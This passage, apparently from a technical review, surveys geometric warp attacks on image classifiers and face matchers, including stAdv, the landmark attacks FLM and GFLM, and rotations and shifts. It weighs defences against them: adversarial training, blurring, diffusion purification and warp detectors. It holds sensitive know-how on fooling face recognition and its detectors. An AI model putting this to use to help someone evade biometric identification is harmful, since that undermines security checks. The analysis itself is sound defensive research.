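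Dabouei and colleagues don't report how accurate the defended classifiers were on unaltered photographs, so some of the counted successes may be ordinary mistakes. Judging by the FGSM column, the PGD-trained classifier probably misidentified at most 19% of the unaltered faces, because noise designed to cause errors rarely corrects one. If so, at least 48 percentage points of GFLM's 67.4% success rate came from the attack itself.

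They attribute this to noisy training images lying off the "manifold" of natural images, the set of pictures that could be real photographs, while landmark attacks produce faces that lie on it. They add that GFLM beats FLM because its faces keep a more natural structure. They didn't test either claim. A test would measure how natural each warped face is and check whether the more natural ones fool the defended network more often at the same displacement.

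### stAdv images and noise-trained networks

Xiao and colleagues had already run a similar test on digits and small photographs. They trained networks on L∞ noise of up to 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. These are the success rates against the PGD-trained versions, with the Carlini–Wagner attack as a second kind of noise:

| Network | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
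| Digits, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| Digits, model C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise attacks may have caused almost no additional errors. The large noise-trained network that Dai and colleagues used gets 14.5% of unaltered photographs wrong, which is close to the 14.9% and 13.9% in the last row. A smaller one that Engstrom and colleagues tested gets 19.8% wrong. If Xiao and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, errors the networks make without any attack explain most of the noise figures, and stAdv raised the error rate by only about 17 to 29 percentage points.

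But stAdv was also at a disadvantage because, by their description, Xiao and colleagues computed the warped images on undefended networks and then tested the defended ones on them. An attacker with full access would compute the warp on the defended network. When Dai and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network classified only 6.3% of the warped photographs correctly.

The two tests don't use warps of exactly the same strength. Dai and colleagues cite the original stAdv paper for a limit of 0.05 on the warp, but in that paper 0.05 is the weight of the smoothness penalty, and the shifts have no limit. The difference between 31.6% fooled and 93.7% misclassified is still large, most likely because the later attack targeted the defended network directly.

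### Rotations and shifts of the whole image

The rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tested are a much simpler warp. For digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the limits were 30 degrees and three pixels. The full search tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per image. The weaker attacks were the same as on ImageNet: 200 gradient steps, or the worst of ten random combinations. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

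| Network | Unaltered | One random warp | Worst of ten | Gradient steps | All 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| Digits, L∞ training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |

On digit images, training against pixel noise made the network far more vulnerable to these warps. Nearly all of the difference came from shifts. When the attack could only shift the digit, accuracy was 89.8% with ordinary training and 34.1% with training against noise. When it could only rotate the digit, the two networks scored about the same (71.0% and 72.0%).

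On CIFAR-10, noise training made little difference. The noise-trained network stayed correct under every combination for 7.5% of the photographs it could classify, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary network. There was no noise-trained network for ImageNet.

A tester who relied on gradients would have drawn the wrong conclusion on both datasets. On digits, noise training looks harmless under the gradient attack (79.8% and 81.2%), but accuracy drops to almost nothing under the full search. On CIFAR-10, noise training looks seriously harmful under the gradient attack (62.7% and 33.2%), but the full search doesn't confirm this. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges, so a gradient attack from one starting point can easily miss them.

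They also checked whether the networks were failing because part of the image had moved out of the frame. They added a black border to each picture, wide enough to keep everything visible, and retrained the networks on the bordered pictures. The full search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Adding PGD noise to the rotated and shifted images reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses that each attack caused alone. This suggests that noise and whole-image warps exploit largely separate weaknesses.

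### Training on the worst of ten

Showing the network randomly rotated and shifted images during training is the obvious remedy. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with a stricter version that draws ten random warps of each image and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy under the full search:

| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
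| Random warps | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, training on random warps barely helped and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. Training on the worst of ten random warps of each image raised accuracy on warped images by 21 points and left accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76.1%. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because the network classifies ten versions of each image instead of one but still needs only one gradient calculation.

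The networks did better still when they classified several randomly warped copies of each input and took a majority vote. Combined with the stricter training, voting raised the best results to 98%, 82% and 56%.

Face matchers already have a partial defence against this attack, because alignment undoes most of these rotations and shifts. The experiment is more useful as evidence that training a model to resist noise doesn't automatically make it resist rotations and shifts.

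### Why noise and movement can call for different features

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both attacks. Their proof uses an artificial "image" with one strong value and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the values follow normal distributions:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N\Big(y,\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N\Big(\frac{\alpha y}{\sqrt d},\,1\Big)$$

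With $\alpha=2$ and $d=400$, the strong value $x_0$ averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Each of the 400 weak values averages only +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 54% of the time. However, the sign of their sum is right as often as the sign of $x_0$.

The noise attack can change every value by up to $2\alpha/\sqrt d$, which is 0.2 here. That is enough to turn an average of +0.1 into −0.1, so the weak values look exactly as if they came from the opposite label. The strong value's average only drops from 1 to 0.8, so it still predicts the label well.

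The spatial attack changes no values but can swap the strong value with one of its neighbours. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives 49 possible positions. A classifier that reads the strong value from its usual place can now find a weak value there, and at least one of the 48 weak values within reach almost certainly has the wrong sign. The 352 weak values out of reach stay where they are. The accuracy of two simple classifiers shows the conflict:

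| Classifier uses | No attack | Noise attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong value | 97.7% | 94.5% | about 0% |
| The 352 weak values out of reach | 97.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

The theorem rules out any classifier that does well in both columns. An attacker can use noise to flip the weak values of an image labelled +1, so that its strong value points to +1 but its weak values point to −1. An attacker can also take an image labelled −1 and hide its strong value among neighbouring values, so that the usual place seems to hold a value typical of +1 while the weak values still point to −1. The two resulting images are almost indistinguishable but have different true labels, so any classifier that gets one right will usually get the other wrong.

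Formally, if $N$ is the number of positions the strong value can reach, the average of a classifier's error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac12-O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big)$$

where the last term shrinks as $N$ grows. Random guessing gives an average error of one half. For $\alpha=2$, at least 200 weak values and 49 positions, Tramèr and Boneh estimate that the average error can't fall below about 42.5%, although separate classifiers can keep their error under 10% against either attack alone.

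### What the theorem does not prove about faces

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real data. The spatial attack in their proof only has to hide one decisive value among neighbours that look alike, but a face has two eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin texture. A smooth warp also moves neighbouring pixels together, so they keep their order. The proof also models rotations and shifts of the whole image, which alignment mostly cancels.

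The conflict also depends on the size of the noise budget. In the example above, suppose the noise can change each value by at most 0.05 instead of 0.2. Even after this noise, the weak values lean the right way, with an average of 0.05. The classifier that uses 352 of them is right 83% of the time under noise and 97% under the spatial attack, which is a reasonable compromise. Experiments are needed to determine whether a face matcher has the severe trade-off or this milder one.

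In digit networks, a defence against noise can be useless against movement. Tramèr and Boneh examined a network trained on L∞ noise of 0.3 and found that its first layer acts as a threshold, so changes that leave a dark pixel below 0.3 have little effect. Most pixels in a digit image are pure black or pure white, so the permitted noise can't push a black pixel past the threshold. A one-pixel shift turns black pixels at the edge of a stroke fully white, well past the threshold. Face photographs contain many intermediate greys, so a face network could not rely on the same thresholding.

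### The price of resisting both

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on L∞ noise and on rotations and shifts together. In one version, the network trained on both altered copies of each image, and in the other only on the more harmful copy. They then let the attacker choose whichever attack worked on each image:

| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
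| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both copies | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| The more harmful copy | 83.8% | 65.7% |

Joint training was far better than training on one attack, but it had drawbacks. On digits, the specialised networks kept 91.4% accuracy against noise and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. A single network that matched both might reach 91.4% against an attacker free to choose either attack, but the best joint network reached 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on noise of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against that noise, while the best joint network withstood both attacks on 65.7% of images. Across the experiments, resisting several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error. The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

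An attacker who combines warps with pixel noise does more damage than one who uses either alone. Tramèr and Boneh made the attacker split one budget between the two, for example using half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted noise. This limits the attacker more than the test by Engstrom and colleagues, which allowed the full budget for both. Accuracy still fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, although the networks had trained on both attacks separately. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

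### Local and global warps

Noise training reduced the success of stAdv and the landmark attacks, but made digit networks worse at handling shifts. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, propose that the effect depends on whether the warp is local or global. Their local attack shifts each pixel separately, while their global attack uses one formula with six adjustable numbers to rotate, shift, resize, stretch or slant the whole image.

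They trained networks on PGD noise and averaged the accuracy over several strengths of each attack. Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs of objects in 256 categories:

| Images | Local, ordinary training | Local, noise training | Global, ordinary training | Global, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14.4% | 38.2% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 72.3% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 34.6% | 88.0% | 49.7% | 21.7% |

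Sun and colleagues found that noise training improved resistance to local warps but reduced resistance to global ones on all three datasets. Increasing the number of PGD steps in training produced the same pattern. They conclude that resistance to noise and to local warps increase together, but that there is a fundamental trade-off between resistance to noise and to global warps.

The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than the table suggests, because the global attack relies on gradients. When Engstrom and colleagues used a gradient attack to choose rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 62.7% to 33.2% after noise training, but it did not fall under their full search. Noise training may make the loss smoother, so that gradients lead to harmful warps more reliably. If so, the ordinary network has the same weakness, but the gradient attack fails to find it.

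Searching six numbers exhaustively takes a lot of computation, since ten values of each make a million combinations. Trying a few hundred random combinations on both networks would take far less and would show whether the global fall is real. The evidence for a real trade-off is stronger on digits, where the full search found one.

### Not all local warps behave alike

How well noise training protects against local warps also depends heavily on the attack. For noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, Sun and colleagues report 72.3% accuracy, Laidlaw and Feizi 26.6%, and Dai and colleagues 6.3%. The attacks all shift individual pixels, but they differ in the size of the shifts, the number of steps and the rule for smoothness. Sun and colleagues also average over weak and strong attacks.

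Dai and colleagues also tested their network on Elastic, an attack that smooths the displacement field before warping the image. Accuracy was 51.0%, the same as under the noise the network had trained on. At these settings, the noise-trained network withstands smooth warps about as well as it withstands noise, but it hardly withstands sharp warps at all. However, the attacks aren't matched in strength, and without a test of an ordinary network under Elastic, we can't tell how much of the 51.0% is due to training.

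The face results show the opposite pattern. Against the PGD-trained face classifier, stAdv, which moves each pixel separately, was the least successful attack at 39.2%, and GFLM, which moves whole features smoothly, was the most successful at 67.4%. Larger-scale warps may be harder for noise-trained networks to resist, as the local and global distinction would predict, or GFLM may equally have moved features further.

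Landmark warps don't fit neatly into either class. They are smoother than stAdv's fields but change one feature relative to another, which a single formula for the whole image can't do. For a face matcher, the global columns in the table matter less than they appear to, because alignment cancels the rotation, resizing and two shifts that make up four of the global attack's six parameters. Only uneven stretching and slanting would reach the network.

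Sun and colleagues looked for a cause of the vulnerability in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer. Networks trained on noise had sparse maps concentrated on the outlines of objects, while those trained on local warps had similar maps with more scattered points. Networks trained on global warps had dense maps that spread over much of the image. This resembles the artificial example, in which the noise-resistant classifier relies on one strong value and the movement-resistant one on hundreds of weak ones. But showing that sparse maps cause the vulnerability would require changing the maps without changing the training attack.

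Training against noise and training against local warps also differ in how well they protect against the other attack. Dai and colleagues took a network trained on L2 noise and trained it further on stAdv warps alone. Its accuracy against stAdv rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but against L2 noise it fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

### Better preparation for unseen warps

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) introduced a benchmark of unusual attacks and found that training on L2 noise gave more protection than training on L∞ noise, the most popular choice. The ranking was reversed for the warps that Dai and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Their L∞-trained network scored 6.3% on stAdv and 51.0% on Elastic, while their L2-trained network scored 0.8% and 45.1%.

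Dai and colleagues got larger gains by changing the training loss. They proved that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most proportional to

$$\max_{x'\in C_1(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2$$

averaged over the images, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. Here $h(x)$ is the list of logits, and $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ are the altered images that each attack permits. They therefore added a penalty for moving the logits, using either worst-case noise or random noise. All the networks in this table trained on L∞ noise and none trained on warps:

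| Added penalty | Unaltered | L∞ noise | stAdv | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 49.8% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 80.7% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Random uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

A penalty on random uniform noise raised accuracy under stAdv by 36 points but lowered it by 7.5 points on unaltered images and 10.4 points under L∞ noise. The penalty on worst-case noise led to much smaller losses but also a smaller gain. None of the penalties changed the Elastic result much.

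The theorem doesn't guarantee that a penalty on noise will also reduce the logit movement under a warp. It adds that movement to the logit movement under noise, and the penalty directly reduces only the noise part. The stAdv column shows that the warp part often shrinks too.

### Face matchers trained on noise

Dabouei and colleagues tested closed-set classifiers, and most of the other results concern digits and everyday objects. Researchers studying open-set face matchers have concentrated on noise. Kilany and Mahfouz describe newer training methods that lose less accuracy on unaltered faces than plain adversarial training does. One also perturbs the network's weights, and another removes noise from its internal features. Such methods could make noise training more practical for matchers, but they don't broaden the range of examples used in training.

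Some recent work tests matchers trained against pixel noise on attacks that redraw the face. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents BoundStyle, an attack that edits a portrait through the image generator StyleGAN3. It searches for small changes to the generator's internal representation of the face that lower the cosine similarity between the edited portrait and another photograph of the same person. The calculation includes cropping and alignment, so the attack favours edits that still work after both. These edits mainly change apparent age, pose and lighting.

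At a false accept rate of 1%, an undefended matcher accepted 99.1% of same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild without an attack and 70.8% under a moderate version of BoundStyle. Adding pixel-noise training changed the acceptance rates under BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. Each of the two test sets had around 200 pairs, so this change is about two pairs and could be chance. Training on BoundStyle edits combined with some pixel noise raised the 70.8% to 84.3%.

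Noise training did help against DiffPrivate, a different face-editing attack, by up to 9.3 points. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate mixes faint pixel noise in with its visible edits, which explains the gain. Noise training seems to have removed the effect of the noise but not that of the visible edits.

BoundStyle changes skin and lighting as well as shape, so it isn't a warp. It is still relevant to landmark attacks, because ageing and pose alter the outline and apparent proportions of a face, and noise training gave almost no protection. The strongest edits are less useful as evidence because they also made people much worse at telling whether the two photographs showed the same person.

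*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports a better result for noise-trained matchers, which resisted synthetic faces that fooled a matcher with a proved guarantee against pixel noise. The paper suggests they resisted because their match thresholds were much higher and their similarity scores differed greatly from those of the attacker's substitute network. Both reasons are specific to that attack, which aims at impersonation and relies on transfer. A high threshold helps someone who wants to dodge recognition unless genuine pairs also score higher, and an attacker who computes a warp on the matcher itself doesn't need it to transfer.

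## Cleaning and detecting warped faces

An operator who buys a matcher from a supplier usually can't retrain it, but can still clean each photograph before matching or run a detector that rejects altered ones. Researchers developed both defences mainly to counter noise, and a cleaning step has much less to remove from a warped photograph.

### Blurring, rounding and compression

The simplest cleaning step replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it. If an attacker's noise raises and lowers pixels by 8 levels in a chequerboard pattern, each block contains five changes in one direction and four in the other, so the average change is less than one level. Averaging also reduces random noise to about a third of its strength.

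An averaging filter does not move warped facial features back into place. If an attack has shifted an edge of the nose three pixels to the right, the filter softens the edge, but its midpoint stays three pixels off.

Quantising, which rounds pixel values to a few levels, works in a similar way. With steps of 32, a pixel at 100 rounds to 96, and it still rounds to 96 if noise moves it to 92 or 108. If a shifted edge changes a pixel from 51 to 204, rounding keeps most of the change because the two values are several steps apart. JPEG compression represents each 8 by 8 block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel consists largely of fine patterns, while the position of a mouth depends mostly on coarse ones.

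The argument fits landmark attacks better than dense ones such as stAdv. An stAdv field can move neighbouring parts of an edge in different directions by a fraction of a pixel, and averaging evens out some of those differences.

Xiao and colleagues tested a three-by-three averaging blur on stAdv images, almost all of which had fooled the networks without it. After the blur, three digit networks classified 59%, 64% and 80% of the images correctly, and two CIFAR-10 networks classified 45% and 50% correctly. For noise attacks, they report recovered accuracies of up to about 70% for FGSM and about 80% for Carlini–Wagner.

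Blurring is therefore less effective against stAdv than against noise, but it still helps. This is probably partly because stAdv stops raising the wrong label's score once it is the highest, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can restore the right answer. Some of the remaining errors may come from the blur itself, which removes a lot of detail from a 32-pixel photograph, but Xiao and colleagues don't report accuracy on blurred images that weren't attacked.

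The averaging filter doesn't help against an attacker who knows about it. stAdv succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it was run on the network with the filter added as an extra layer.

For faces, Deb and colleagues placed several cleaning methods in front of ArcFace in the *FaceGuard* tests. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted, with the attack column averaged over six attacks:

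| Cleaning method | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 34.3% |
| Feature Distillation (based on JPEG) | 94.6% | 41.8% |
| NRP (a trained cleaning network) | 97.5% | 61.4% |
| FaceGuard | 99.8% | 77.5% |

The paper gives no separate figure after cleaning for GFLM, one of the six attacks. ArcFace already accepted 68.0% of GFLM pairs without cleaning. If FaceGuard left that rate unchanged, the other five attacks would have to average about 79% to produce the overall 77.5%, so the overall average is compatible with cleaning having no benefit against warps.

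FaceGuard may struggle to undo a warp. Its cleaning network predicts the noise in a photograph and subtracts it, and its training penalises large corrections. To move a displaced nose back this way, the network would have to make large corrections along every edge of the nose.

### Adding noise and redrawing the image

Diffusion models offer a more powerful kind of cleaning. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure, which first mixes the suspect image $x'$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

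$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

The setting $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise), and $\alpha$ falls as $t^*$ rises. With the usual schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 at $t^*=0.1$. At that setting, the photograph keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels, five times the common attack budget of 8. The diffusion model then removes this noise, which should remove the attacker's noise too.

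A warp is harder to remove this way. A nose that an attacker has narrowed still looks realistic, so a model that makes pictures realistic may leave it narrow.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and compared it with networks trained on one kind of attack:

| Defence | Unaltered | L∞ noise | L2 noise | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on L∞ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
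| Training on stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure did as well against stAdv as a network trained on stAdv, although its accuracy was 15 points lower than against noise. It also needed a stronger setting for stAdv. On another network, the best $t^*$ was 0.075 for L∞ noise and 0.15 for stAdv, which means DiffPure added noise of roughly 32 and 59 levels. The stronger setting lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

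The result does not show that DiffPure moves features back to where they were. stAdv's shifts are small, so redrawing an edge slightly differently may be enough to disrupt the attack. A landmark attack that moves a nose by four pixels would be a better test, but Nie and colleagues did not include one.

### Stronger attacks on purification

These accuracies depend on how well the attacker can calculate gradients through the cleaning process. Ordinary gradient calculation has to store every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This needs little memory, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

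*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced the earlier gradient method with ordinary gradients through a shortened copy of the diffusion process, averaged over 20 random runs. DiffPure's accuracy under L∞ noise fell from 74.4% to 46.8%, while adversarially trained networks of the same design kept 61% to 63% under a strong standard attack. Adding diffusion cleaning to one adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%.

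*ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and developed another attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise reports that a later evaluation found the original robustness figures too high.

The drops above are for noise attacks, so they do not give a corrected figure for stAdv. But Nie and colleagues also used the adjoint method for their stAdv attack, so the 55.0% is probably too high as well.

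### When cleaning changes the person

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. Their theorem holds for any two collections of images, including photographs of two different people. Enough noise to hide a warp may therefore also hide the differences between people. In that case, the diffusion model has to generate new detail to replace what was lost.

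DiffPure's face experiments don't measure whether cleaning preserves identity, because the classifiers detected attributes such as eyeglasses. Even so, accuracy on unaltered portraits was 93.9% with DiffPure at $t^*=0.4$, compared with 99.4% for a different purifier that gave no protection. At that setting, the noised photograph keeps only about 44% of its contrast, under noise of about 114 pixel levels. If cleaning sometimes removes or adds a pair of glasses, it could easily alter the width of a nose. Such changes tend to lower the similarity score between two photographs of the same person, which helps someone trying to dodge recognition.

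Running time is another obstacle. It grows with the amount of noise, and Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

### A detector trained on Photoshop edits

A detector only has to recognise that someone has changed a face, not recover the original. In *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained one on faces warped with Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool, which has 16 controls, such as nose width and the distance between the eyes. (They are a different team from the one behind Amora.) A script set the controls at random six times for each photograph, producing 1.1 million warped faces to go with 185,000 unaltered ones.

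They trained versions for photographs whose shorter side was 700 or 400 pixels. A professional artist also edited 50 portraits to make people more attractive or change their expressions. The table gives accuracy on an even mix of altered and unaltered faces, where guessing would score 50%:

| Test | 700-pixel version | 400-pixel version |
|---|---|---|
| Random warps with the same tool | 97.1% | 93.7% |
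| Artist's edits with the same tool | 90.0% | 83.0% |
| Artist's edits with a free-form brush | 64.0% | not reported |
| Artist's edits after upload to Facebook | 55.0% | 67.0% |

People could barely detect the random warps. Forty participants saw an original and its warped version side by side for six seconds and picked the altered one 53.5% of the time. On the same task, the 700-pixel detector was right every time. People did better on the artist's edits, spotting 71.1% of them, while the detector spotted 98.0%.

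The Facebook result is the most worrying for practical use. Facebook's processing, which includes extra JPEG compression, leaves the warp in place but removes fine detail that the detector relies on. Printing and scanning 60 photographs had a similar effect, reducing accuracy from 94.2% to 69.2%. The 400-pixel version held up better on Facebook, perhaps because it relies more on the geometry of the face and less on fine detail. Training on compressed and resized images also helped. A 400-pixel version trained without them scored only 57.0%.

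Even the best-performing detector would produce many false alarms if attacks are rare. On random warps, the 700-pixel version caught 94.5% of altered faces and wrongly flagged 0.2% of unaltered ones. If 100 of 100,000 uploads contain a warp, it would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 200 unaltered photographs. The 400-pixel version wrongly flagged 8.4% of unaltered faces, which would mean about 8,400 false alarms. Reshaping filters make the problem worse, because a detector can correctly flag a selfie as warped when the person only used a filter and wasn't attacking the system.

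### Estimating the warp and reversing it

Wang and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the displacement field from the warped photograph alone. It first learned to choose each pixel's shift from 121 whole-pixel options, up to 5 pixels in each direction, and then to give exact values. On the artist's edits with the Photoshop tool, the estimates were off by 0.73 pixels on average.

Applying the estimated field in reverse approximates the original face. This improved the match with the original by 2.2 decibels, which means it removed about 40% of the squared pixel error. On the free-form edits, it increased the error by about 18%. Wang and colleagues point out that many different faces are plausible originals, so it is often impossible to tell from a single photograph how wide the nose was.

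This is the only kind of cleaning described here that directly targets displacement. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the reversed photographs match their owners again, which would be the useful test for face recognition.

### FaceGuard and UniFAD on landmark warps

FaceGuard includes a detector as well as a cleaning network. The system generates its own varied noise during training, so the detector is never trained on GFLM. It still correctly classified 99.61% of a test set split equally between real and GFLM faces. GFLM was the attack it missed most often, accounting for 44 of the 46 altered faces it missed across six attacks. Those 44 were about one in 208 of the GFLM faces.

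Five other detectors, trained on FGSM, PGD and a third noise attack called DeepFool, scored between 50.0% and 51.0% on GFLM, which is no better than guessing. When the training data included GFLM, a plain neural network reached 99.92%. Two detectors that use a matcher's internal features stayed below 54% even then, perhaps because those features mostly describe who the person is.

The high scores may overstate how well a detector recognises an unnatural face. The GFLM images in this test were probably heavily warped, as their low SSIM suggests. They had also gone through the same warping software, while the real photographs had not, so a detector could learn to spot the slight blur from interpolation. Passing the real photographs through the software with all shifts set to almost zero would help separate these explanations.

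*Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2021) introduces UniFAD, a single detector for 25 kinds of attack, including masks, printed photographs and face swaps. Its network has four branches, each trained on a different group of attacks with similar features. With a threshold that wrongly flags 0.2% of real faces, UniFAD detected 94.7% of all attacks and 92.6% of the adversarial ones.

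The paper shows GFLM's detection rate only as a bar in a chart. The six adversarial attacks have equal numbers of test images, so the 92.6% average alone would allow a GFLM rate anywhere from about 55% to 100%. FaceGuard's detector averaged 99.9% on the same six attacks, which puts its GFLM rate above 99%, but it caught fewer than 1% of the physical attacks. UniFAD's average detection rate fell to 80.7% on attack types left out of its training.

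UniFAD's features place GFLM close to several methods that generate faces. Deb and colleagues suggest this is because all of these methods use a generative network, but GFLM instead warps the original photograph with a spline. The similarity seems more likely to come from a shared trace of image processing, such as smoothing.

*SUEDE* (2025) also covers physical and digital attacks together, using one model in place of several specialised detectors, and reports good results on two collections, UniAttackData and JFSFDB. An overall score on a mixed collection is weak evidence that a detector catches warps, because it can score well overall and still miss most attacks of one type.

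None of the tests with reported figures used warps designed to fool the detector. An attacker with access to the detector could add its score to the attack's loss, just as Xiao and colleagues added the blur filter to the network.

### Traces of resampling

A warp usually leaves a statistical trace because most of its new pixels are averages of old ones. For example, enlarging a photograph to twice its width by interpolation makes every second pixel in a row the exact average of its two neighbours, which rarely happens so regularly in an untouched photograph. Early detectors searched for such repeating patterns.

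A smooth warp leaves a less regular trace. Suppose the horizontal shift grows from 0 to 2 pixels across a cheek. Where the shift is 0, 1 or 2 pixels, the software copies pixels and the camera's grain keeps full strength. Where it is 0.5 or 1.5, the software averages two neighbouring pixels, which weakens the grain by about 30% if it is independent between pixels. The cheek therefore has alternating bands of rougher and smoother grain.

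Wang and colleagues tested whether their detector uses traces like these by warping images of random noise. The detector ranked the warped images above the unwarped ones fairly reliably, with an average precision of 92.9 out of 100, although its usual threshold no longer worked. But a detector trained only on warped noise scored 49.6% on faces, so low-level traces evidently help but are not enough on their own.

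Resampling is also common in genuine photographs. Phones correct lens distortion, and people straighten, resize and crop their pictures. The matcher's own alignment step resamples the face too, so a detector has to examine the upload before alignment. A resampling trace confined to the nose or jaw is better evidence of a warp than one that covers the whole image. An attacker can weaken both kinds of trace by warping a large photograph and then shrinking it.

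### Comparing with a trusted photograph

Even after compression, software can check a photograph for warping by comparing it with a trusted photograph of the same person. It can locate the 68 landmarks in both, align them, and measure how far each landmark in the new photograph lies from its expected position. A large enough difference would suggest a warp.

Ordinary differences between photographs can be just as large. On a crop with the eyes 36 pixels apart, turning the head by 10 degrees moves the nose tip about 3 pixels sideways relative to the eyes, assuming the nose tip is 3 centimetres in front of the eyes and the pupils are 6.3 centimetres apart. A smile moves the corners of the mouth. Even on an aligned crop of an unaltered photograph, the positions given by different landmark detectors differ by nearly 2 pixels.

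Camera distance also changes the apparent shape of a face, as the photographs by Noyes and Jenkins showed. If the sides of the nose are 2 centimetres in front of the eyes, the nose looks about 6% wider at 0.32 metres than at 2.70 metres, relative to the distance between the eyes. That is about 1.2 pixels for a nose 20 pixels wide. This change depends on the distance to the camera, although people often call it lens distortion. A lens that bends straight lines adds a further change near the edges of the picture.

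Several trusted photographs of a person would show how much each measurement normally varies. If the measured nose width has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, an alarm triggered by a 2-pixel difference from the average would flag about 18% of unaltered photographs. Raising the limit to 4.5 pixels, or three standard deviations, would reduce this to about 0.3%, assuming a normal distribution, but would miss most smaller warps. Checking ten independent measurements at three standard deviations each would raise the false alarm rate to nearly 3%.

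The comparison also requires the operator to know whose trusted photograph to use. A passport office knows this because the applicant gives a name and may have an earlier passport. A police search of an unknown face starts without a name, and a dodging attack prevents the search from finding one. For passport applications, an official can avoid much of the problem by taking the photograph in person, which removes the chance to warp the file that RAF and the other digital attacks depend on.

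## Training on warps and proving limits on their effect

A network can also train on warps directly. The min-max objective of adversarial training keeps its form, but the inner maximum now runs over displacement fields instead of noise:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in D}L(\theta,\,x_d,\,y)\Big],\qquad x_d(p)=x\big(p+d(p)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of warp fields the attacker may use. It replaces the ball of permitted pixel changes, and training prepares the network only for the warps in $D$.

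### Choosing the set of warps

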